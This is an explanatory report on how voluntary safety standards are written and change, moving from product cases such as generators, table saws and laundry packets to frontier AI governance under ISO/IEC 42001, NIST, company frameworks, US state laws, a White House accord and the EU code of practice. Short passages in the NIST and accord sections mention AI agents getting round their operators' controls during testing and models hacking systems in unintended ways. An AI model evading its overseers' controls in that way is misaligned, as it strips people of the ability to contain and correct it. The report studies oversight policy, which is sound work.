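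CPSC revised the proposal in November 2023. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, objected in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that CPSC's analysis of the effects on small firms was deficient. The commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule and formally withdrew it on 29 September. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gives no technical reason and states only that the commission no longer intends to finish the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objects in general terms to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted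 more amputations.

The test in the saw proposal kept its basic form for years, and no committee weakened the proposal before CPSC abandoned it. The industry's voluntary standard continued to rely mainly on guards and on a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that stops wood from being thrown back at the user. CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to try again.

### Dressers and laundry packets

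Two other household hazards led to stricter voluntary standards. ASTM International writes F2057, the stability standard for dressers and similar furniture. The standard's older test involved hanging 50 pounds on one open drawer of an empty dresser. Parents whose children had been killed by falling furniture argued that this didn't resemble a real bedroom, where a child may open several full drawers and climb them.

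In the STURDY Act of December 2022, Congress told CPSC to issue a mandatory standard within a year. The Act required tests that simulate the weight of a child up to 60 pounds and account for carpet, loaded drawers, several open drawers and the force of a moving child. It allowed CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard that met these requirements. ASTM published a stricter F2057 early in 2023, and CPSC made it mandatory that year. The rule still seems to be in force, since a January 2026 entry in CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* extends its paperwork requirements.

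ASTM F2057, the stability standard for dressers, relied on performance criteria both before and after the STURDY Act. It became stricter because its tests came closer to how children use furniture. The effect on injuries will take years to appear because families keep their old dressers.

The standard for liquid laundry packets achieved a similar result without a law. *Principles for Measuring the Impact of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2023), a white paper by ANSI and UL's standards organisation (ULSE), describes what happened. CPSC warned in 2012 that children were swallowing the packets and injuring their eyes with them, and its chair, Inez Tenenbaum, asked industry to act in 2013. ASTM brought together manufacturers, consumer groups, doctors, regulators and testing laboratories, and published a standard in October 2015. It covered packaging, labels, and how the packets taste and dissolve.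 By December 2016, industry reported that nearly all packets on sale complied.

A study of the standard's results by CPSC staff found significant declines in hospital admissions and in emergency visits per packet sold, but no fall in the total number of emergency visits. About 170 of every million children under five still went to an emergency department each year because of a packet. The committee reaffirmed the standard in 2022 without changing it.

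The remedy may partly explain the high compliance. A detergent manufacturer could change the container and add a bitter taste without making the detergent worse, whereas a generator manufacturer has to redesign the engine to reduce emissions.

### Green electronics and the first eco-labels

Large buyers can also put pressure on a standard. EPEAT is an environmental label for electronics. Its criteria for computers came from IEEE 1680.1, which manufacturers, environmental groups and others wrote under the engineering society IEEE. A product had to meet every required criterion and could earn a higher level by meeting optional ones, much like a farm under LEO-4000. From 2007, a presidential order required federal agencies to choose EPEAT products for most of their purchases of such equipment.

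This made it costly for manufacturers to leave EPEAT. In July 2012 Apple withdrew its computers from EPEAT, shortly after launching a laptop whose glued-in battery was hard to remove. San Francisco officials announced that city departments would stop buying Apple computers, and Apple rejoined within days.

The buyers kept Apple in the scheme but didn't settle what the criteria should require. When IEEE revised the standard, repair advocates wanted firmer requirements for replaceable parts, ordinary tools and access to repair information. They later complained that manufacturers had used their votes to keep these requirements weak or optional. Manufacturers replied that such rules would restrict the design of thin and durable products. The dispute was about how strict the criteria should be and also about their form, such as whether to require screws instead of glue or to limit the time it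 takes to replace a battery.

Green Seal and SCS at first avoided such votes by writing their own criteria. Both started in 1989 and were the first eco-labels in the United States (Stewart 2023, *Green Seal and SCS*). Green Seal awards its label to products that meet all its requirements for a category, such as paint or paper. SCS, which later wrote the first draft of LEO-4000, mostly certifies single claims, such as "10% recycled content", so a manufacturer can choose a claim its product already meets. Both now take public comments on new standards and review them every five years.

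Industry couldn't outvote the labels' owners, so it bypassed them, as LEO-4000's opponents later bypassed its committee. In the mid-1990s a large industry group lobbied the World Trade Organization to restrict eco-labels through trade rules. Green Seal and environmental groups formed an organisation to lobby against this and mostly succeeded, though Stewart thinks the effort may have distracted Green Seal from its other work.

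Control over the criteria didn't bring customers. In polls from the late 1980s and early 1990s, consumers claimed they would pay more for greener products, but neither label had much success in shops. Certification was also expensive. Green Seal typically charged $3,500 to $10,000 for an evaluation, plus an annual fee in the same range, and Stewart estimates that meeting some standards could add as much as 50 percent to manufacturing costs.

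During the 1990s both organisations turned to institutional buyers. Green Seal spent years advising companies and government agencies on purchasing policies, and its certifications grew quickly only in the late 2000s, when those policies created demand. The US Environmental Protection Agency now recommends both organisations' standards to federal buyers, and each organisation has certified tens of thousands of products. Green Seal thus found a market while keeping control of its criteria, but this took almost two decades and required buyers with written purchasing policies.

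### What accompanied stricter standards

The table compares the cases. "Early demand" means the first specific request the standard's writers had to respond to, which often came from outside the committee.

| Case | Early demand | Result | Form of the criteria | Who pressed | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators, UL 2201 | Emission limits (2016) | Stricter: emission limit and shut-off | Performance throughout | CPSC | Almost all deaths averted in simulations, but low uptake |
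| Generators, G300 | Emission limits (2016) | Stricter than before, weaker than the demand: shut-off only | Performance, with a different metric | CPSC, though manufacturers chose the remedy | 87% of deaths averted in simulations of the 2018 edition |
| Table saws | Cut of at most 3.5 mm (2017) | Proposal withdrawn (2025) | Performance throughout | CPSC, against objections over cost and competition | None from the proposal |
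| Dressers, F2057 | More realistic stability tests | Stricter, then compulsory (2023) | Performance, with a harder test | Parents, then Congress | Too early to tell |
| Laundry packets | Request for voluntary action (2013) | New standard (2015) | Mixed | CPSC | Fewer emergency visits per packet sold |
| Computers, IEEE 1680.1 | Firmer repair criteria | Weaker than advocates wanted | Required and optional criteria | Repair advocates, against manufacturers | Unclear |
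| Green Seal | Its own criteria | Wide uptake after institutions asked for it | Pass or fail on all requirements | Institutional buyers | Unclear |

None of these standards moved neatly from a list of forbidden practices to a neutral measure of results. The product safety standards used performance criteria almost from the start, and the arguments were about what to measure and how strict the limits should be. Generator manufacturers, for example, moved the measurement from the exhaust to the air around the machine.

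The standards that got stricter did so when somebody outside the committee could impose an alternative. Congress gave CPSC a deadline on dressers, and ASTM revised its standard within months. CPSC had been studying the generator problem for ten years, but the generator committees acted only after it published limits. Better knowledge may explain some of that timing, since by then the University of Alabama and NIST had shown that lower emissions were feasible and how much they helped.

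The table saw case shows that a proposed rule isn't enough. Saws differed from generators in two ways that may matter. Generator manufacturers could offer a cheap partial remedy, but saw manufacturers had nothing similar between a better guard and a blade that reacts to flesh. The saw remedy was also closely associated with one competitor. Licensing worried the CPSC's Peter Feldman in the generator case too. In 2023 he voted to publish the proposal but asked for comments on intellectual property. He was acting chairman when the commission abandoned the saw rule.

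The threat of regulation has probably become less credible since then. In September 2026 CPSC (2026) announced that it had eliminated more obsolete provisions under the administration's deregulation policy, though it left existing protections unchanged. Some threat remains, since in August 2025 the commission voted to send a draft rule on lithium-ion batteries for e-bikes and scooters to the White House for review. It considered many provisions of the voluntary standards adequate but wanted additional ones, and it found that the products didn't substantially comply with the existing ones. The economic case for the battery rule is weaker than for generators, since the commission's central estimate is $155 million in yearly costs and $100 million in yearly benefits.

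Purchasers more clearly influence whether manufacturers adopt a standard than how strict it is. Their demand led manufacturers to certify products with Green Seal and led Apple to return to EPEAT, but a buyer who requires a label accepts whatever criteria the committee has set. Manufacturers that would lose too many sales by leaving then have more reason to fight over the text.

### Selection and measurement

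These cases aren't a random sample. Researchers and journalists write about disputes, and a committee that quietly improves a draft gives them less to write about. Stewart's history belongs to a collection of case studies commissioned to inform AI safety standards, and the organisers asked especially for high-stakes standards, demanding audits, and voluntary rules that later shaped regulation. The collection suggests how standards can work or fail, but it can't show how often either happens.

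The starting points also differ. SCS-001 was a full draft, the generator and saw demands came from a regulator, and repair advocates asked for changes to an existing standard. Any of these may have been a bargaining position. Suppose a drafter who wants an emission limit of 150 grams an hour opens with 75, expecting to concede. If the committee settles on 150, the standard looks half as strict as the first draft, but the drafter got what she wanted. The published drafts won't show this, though private notes or interviews might.

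The effect on harm is even harder to establish. In *Assessing the Human Health and Safety Impacts of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2022), a CPSC-sponsored project, four undergraduates (Uy, Rosenstein and colleagues) concluded that the commission can't reliably determine how voluntary standards affect safety. Their report wasn't peer-reviewed, but the ANSI and ULSE white paper, written by professionals, describes many of the same obstacles.

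UL's standards organisation had difficulty measuring the effect of its own standard for garage door openers. The main national injury database covers only hospital emergency departments, so it misses people who see a family doctor or treat themselves. The organisation also lacked figures on how many openers were in use, and couldn't separate the standard's effect from other causes of the decline in injuries. It still made what the white paper calls a "credible determination" that the standard had helped, which may be right, although UL was assessing its own work.

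Missing sales figures can even reverse a conclusion. If sales of a product double and injuries stay level, each unit has become half as dangerous, but someone who sees only the injury total would conclude that nothing has improved. The laundry packet committee first compared injuries with population, then switched to sales when it realised how fast the market was growing. Injuries per packet are better for judging whether the packets got safer, and injuries per child for judging how much harm is left.

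A standard can fail to reduce injuries because it is weak or because few firms follow it, so the white paper treats effectiveness and conformance as separate components of impact. CPSC couldn't separate the two using total deaths from generators, so it had to simulate what compliant machines would do.

Recent data can also mislead because some deaths are reported late. In May 2021, CPSC's records showed 89 generator deaths for 2019 and 54 for 2020, a fall of 39 percent soon after the first generators with shut-off switches went on sale. A year later, the records showed 95 and 103, a rise of 8 percent. Estimates of non-fatal injuries are even less certain. CPSC estimates that hospital emergency departments treated 23,318 people for generator poisoning from 2004 to 2021, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11,709 to 34,927.

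Comparing countries avoids some gaps in product data but creates others. The Standards Council of Canada found that countries more active in ISO's technical committees had fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, after controlling for other factors. In a follow-up study, the relationship held for men but not for women. Committees may have written standards that protect men better, as the original air-bag test did, or men may do more of the dangerous jobs that standards cover. Neither study can show whether any particular standard, strict or weak, prevented a death.

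## What safety standards exist for frontier AI, and who writes them?

In December 2026, none of the main documents that set safety requirements specifically for frontier AI is a voluntary consensus standard. The nearest is ISO/IEC 42001, which an international committee wrote for any organisation that develops or uses AI, whether it trains frontier models or just puts a chatbot on its website. The others are guidance from the US government, reports from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, companies' own policies, and a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. People often call these documents standards, and some may become standards later, but outsiders had no vote on any of them. (The European Union has a separate code of practice and its own standards programme.)

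| Document | Who may take part | Who decides on the text | What the public can read | Main type of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each | The final text, for a fee | Process |
| NIST guidance on AI | Varies: the public, workshop participants or consortium members | NIST | The final text, and often drafts | Process |
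| White House framework for testing models (August 2026) | Large developers met officials | The administration | Nothing, as of September | Unknown |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Member companies | Member companies | The final reports | Mostly process |
| Company safety frameworks | Whomever the company consults | The company | The current text | Process, with some capability thresholds |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The administration and invited companies | The signatories | The full text | Process |

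### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners can take part only through their national standards body, which in the United States is ANSI. Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of them are against. ANSI's balance rule doesn't apply to that vote, because each country's vote counts the same whether its delegation consists mainly of software companies or of consumer groups.

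The standard requires an organisation to run a management system for AI. Managers must adopt a policy and make someone responsible for it. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct any failures it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving out the rest.

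ISO/IEC 42001 sets criteria for an organisation's processes and lets the organisation set its own limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two developers test whether their models would help a novice make a dangerous virus. One cancels the release if the model helps at all, and the other accepts a modest increase in risk. Both could be certified if they set their limit beforehand, did the assessment and kept the records. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited audit firm, had certified it to the standard. The certificate is evidence of how Anthropic manages AI, but it doesn't show that any particular Claude model is safe.

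### NIST and its AI centre

NIST's best-known document on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST held workshops and took public comments on drafts, much as a standards developer would, but it could finish the text without a vote. The framework has organisations choose and document suitable measures of risk, but it doesn't set values that a system must reach.

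In 2025 NIST also started a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST collects views on a topic, writes an early text, and offers it to a private standards developer, whose committee can change it. This could save the committee months of work. But a ready-made text can give opponents something to attack early, as SCS-001 did. NIST's drafts will probably provoke less resistance because they cover subjects like documentation and testing.

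A small centre inside NIST works on frontier models. This autumn the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and the centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

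Before writing the practices, NIST consulted more than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society at a workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Feedback on the practices themselves came from a smaller task group in NIST's AI consortium, for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Those organisations know most about such incidents, but the practices concern the conduct of the developers among them.

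The centre may not be able to do much more than this. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Without published research from the centre, members of any future standards committee would have few independent facts to check the developers' own test results against.

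The administration has also written a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. President Trump ordered work on it in June, and in early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to settle it. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test for hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But outsiders can't tell how demanding the framework is, or whether it changed between the first draft and the final version.

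### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop frontier models can become members, and the members run it. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside evaluators. The reports are free to read, but the Forum holds no public vote on them and has no duty to answer objections.

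The forum doesn't meet Circular A-119's definition of a consensus body, because a university or consumer group can't join and outvote the developers. It would also score at least three out of four on Chiao and colleagues' scale of friendliness to sponsors.

Such a club is useful because its members can discuss new ways around a model's safeguards without making them public, and can agree on what terms like "capability threshold" mean before anyone tries to write a standard. But its reports show what the developers are willing to recommend to one another, not what a balanced committee would have demanded.

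### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. According to the report, several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies decided this themselves, mostly without a legal requirement.

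Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI. He describes voluntary commitments by the leading developers as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, but considers them the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one person's judgments, and he notes that the weakness may come from how the companies designed their commitments rather than how capable their models are.

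A company that writes its own safety policy can make major changes to it on its own, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

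Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Members of standards committees make much the same argument when they threaten to leave.

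Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied in the same article that he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually under the new policy, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on the company's lead is also a problem, because a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, which is when the new version releases Anthropic from it.

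It is hard to say which version would reduce risk more. Anthropic might have abandoned the old pledge the first time keeping it meant giving up a product, and outsiders may learn things from the new reports that they otherwise wouldn't. But the revision moved the policy from a fixed consequence towards process criteria, and Anthropic could make that change without a vote. Anthropic published its reasons, but unlike a committee that changes a listed draft under ANSI's rules, it didn't have to invite comments or answer objectors.

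Other companies keep similar freedom. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### How state laws use these documents

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives company frameworks some legal force. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

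The law doesn't name any standard and requires companies only to describe their approach, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, a NIST document or a report from the Frontier Model Forum. The phrase "industry-consensus" also sets a lower bar than ANSI's definition of consensus, because a practice could qualify if the companies agreed on it among themselves. The forum's reports could therefore gain legal weight even though no user, insurer or regulator voted on them.

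SB 53 also requires developers to describe their approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to have an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its policy, but the company still decides how strict that policy is. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy did not automatically change what California can enforce.

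*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this division of labour. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The hope is that later legislators can use the evidence to decide what to require. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, and the report concedes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate what companies tell it. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that handles incident reports. These moves don't refute the report's argument, but they show how few experts there are.

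New York and Illinois have followed California's model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That was closer to a performance criterion, although it included no measure of the risk. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's SB 53 does. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out Illinois for requiring "safety audits".

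Audit laws need competent auditors, which California's SB 813 and AB 1405 try to provide. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Crowell & Moring describes California's autumn 2026 laws as creating "an AI auditor validation process". Such a process can establish who is fit to audit, but auditors will still need criteria to audit against.

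### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

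These are process criteria, with one partial exception. The companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This clause describes a result, but it lacks the test and threshold that a performance criterion needs. The signatories promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", so they may add these later.

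The accord isn't legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no rules on who may audit, how independent the auditor must be, which methods to use, or whether anyone must publish the results. The article calls the external audit the most interesting part of the accord, but notes that an evaluator the company hires and pays is different from one a public body appoints.

Some auditors have asked for stricter rules. The chief executive of Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, argued in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. A second auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both would benefit from rules that favour established audit firms, but they have a point. As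 in the hard-hat example, changing who verifies compliance can alter a standard's effect as much as changing its limits.

On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
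- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor who starts early might help write sensible standards, but might also end up assessing a company against criteria they worked out together. The controls have to cover "critical areas", which nobody has yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Semafor.

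The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If they write those standards there, the companies under audit will draft the criteria for their own audits. The accord lacks the support of some large companies. The chief executive of Microsoft, a founder of the forum, attended the September meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

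Writing standards in a closed group also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The 2004 statute that protects open and balanced standards developers from automatic antitrust liability would probably not cover a private meeting of six competitors. This gives the companies a reason to take their drafts to an accredited standards developer, even if they would rather exclude outsiders.

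The accord leaves room for legislation "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, including outside evaluation. A more demanding proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It would have NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear materials. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies.

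That would take the drafting away from the developers, but governments may not be ready for it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance. The November proposal would give the American agencies six months to publish their hazard levels, and NIST's AI centre would have to do its share of the work on $10 million a year.

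## How did the EU's AI rules change while they were being drafted?

The closest AI counterpart to LEO-4000 is a set of AI safety rules from the European Union, because the EU published three drafts of them before the final text. Both the rules and the drafting process come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act states companies' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to other documents.

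A code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission organized the drafting, and independent chairs wrote the text. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Unlike the code, these are consensus standards, but they are mostly about kinds of AI other than the frontier AI the code covers. The code's drafts describe it as a temporary measure until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist, so a committee like JTC 21 may one day rewrite it.

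### Who wrote the code

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, led four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. A consultation before drafting received 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft received 354. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 336 submissions in the next round.

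Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas for the second, and less than three weeks for the third. The deadlines were short because the Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. A company with a legal department in Brussels can meet short deadlines more easily than a charity with one person working on AI.

The companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected that nobody else could attend and predicted that the companies would do most of the work on the code. That probably overstates their role, because the chairs wrote the text and also held working group meetings that others could join. However, the workshops let the companies explain in private why a clause was unworkable,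 with nobody present who had an interest in contradicting them.

### What changed between November 2024 and July 2025

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was more of an outline than a set of rules. Its chairs called it "light in detail", left most of the performance indicators blank and printed open questions beside the clauses. SCS-001, by contrast, was already in use. Much of the later drafting of the code therefore filled in what was missing, and the number of clauses is a poor measure of its stringency. The safety part had 17 measures in November, 19 commitments in December, 16 in March and 10 in the final code of July 2025, partly because the chairs merged them.

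#### The list of systemic risks

The November draft named six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The final code names four. It no longer lists automated AI research separately, but its description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other AI models, so that change was mostly organizational.

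Discrimination became a lower priority as the code was drafted. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, had asked the chairs to broaden this risk and drop the words "large-scale", which it feared would leave out small minorities. The December draft kept discrimination on the main list of risks, but in March the chairs moved it to a second list of risks that companies could consider. The final code requires companies to search systematically for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides whether discrimination by its model counts as one.

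The AI Act gave the chairs an argument for this change, because it defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also reject job applicants unfairly. But the Act didn't require the change. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The companies benefited from the shorter list, but it is unclear whether they brought it about, because the drafts don't record who asked for which edit.

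#### External evaluation

Under the November draft, signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft didn't define "sufficient", and it included an open question about when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. The December draft kept a commitment on external risk assessment, and by March the chairs had added exceptions.

The final code requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets certain conditions, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The first exception will rarely help a company whose new model is more capable than any earlier model. The second could matter more, because few people have the skills to do this testing.

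The two new exceptions loosened this clause, but it also became stricter because a company that meets neither exception now has a definite duty instead of an undefined one. The final code also requires companies to give outside researchers free access to suitable versions of a model after its release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The November draft had only called for independent testing "as appropriate".

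The Act provides a clearer basis for the exceptions than for the duty to use outside evaluators. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, and a recital allows internal testing. The chairs kept a requirement that the law didn't clearly demand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies dictated the text.

#### Performance indicators and risk thresholds

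The chairs originally planned three layers: broad measures, more specific sub-measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) to show whether a company had complied. The December draft contained sample KPIs, some of them numerical. The March draft dropped the KPI layer, which didn't return, though some of the detail moved into the measures. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the result as "a more streamlined structure".

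The final code sets numerical limits on how long a company may take to act, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, but none on how much a model may help someone build a weapon or how often its safeguards may fail.

Companies set those limits themselves. The November draft required signatories to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. The final code still lets each company define its tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and the company must allow a safety margin. A company can go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by its own criteria. The November draft also mentioned a cost-benefit analysis as one possible ground for proceeding, but the final rule on this decision does not.

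So the procedure got stricter, but the code, like ISO/IEC 42001, still did not specify a level of safety. The reason was probably technical, since there was no agreed number to put in the code. The chairs' questions in November suggest that they would have welcomed one.

#### Public disclosure

The requirements for public disclosure are the ones that most clearly loosened. The November draft committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, though they could black out passages that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. The March draft limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final code keeps that condition and requires only summaries, with exceptions for similarly safe models. The AI Office receives the frameworks and reports themselves.

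Both the Act's limits and the companies' interests favoured publishing less. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't mention publishing safety reports, so a company asked to publish more could reasonably reply that the law didn't require it. Full reports might also help attackers, as the chairs acknowledged from the start. None of this explains why summaries should be necessary only in some cases, and that part of the change mainly suits the companies.

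| Matter | November 2024 | December 2024 and March 2025 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Named systemic risk | Kept in December; optional in March | Companies must consider fundamental rights but decide what qualifies | Loosened |
| Automated AI research | Named systemic risk | Not a separate risk by March | Part of loss of control | Merged |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, undefined | Kept; exceptions by March | Required, with two exceptions | Clearer, with exceptions |
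| Outside testing after release | "As appropriate" | Kept | Free access for researchers, with an exception | Tightened |
| Performance indicators | Planned, mostly blank | Samples in December; dropped in March | None as a separate layer | Dropped |
| Risk thresholds | Tiers set by each company | Tiers set by each company | Measurable tiers set by each company, with a safety margin | Tightened in procedure |
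| Public disclosure | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Limited in March to what is necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Loosened |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Kept | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Tightened |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also find that the code isn't uniformly weak. They think the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. They worry more about how much discretion companies have in carrying out their duties, which fits the pattern in the thresholds.

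### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code within weeks of its publication. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed by August 2025.

In February 2025, Meta said it wouldn't sign the code as it then stood. The third draft, released in March, was shorter and required less disclosure. The timing is consistent with pressure from companies, but the chairs had announced in December that the third draft would probably bring significant changes. Meta still didn't sign, so if the chairs softened the text to win it over, they failed.

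Refusing to sign the code also achieves less than ignoring LEO-4000 did, because a developer that refuses must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. This may be why most of the large American developers signed the code, even though some of them had criticised it. The chairs also had a reason to keep the code close to the Act, since a company could reject anything extra and still claim to comply with the law.

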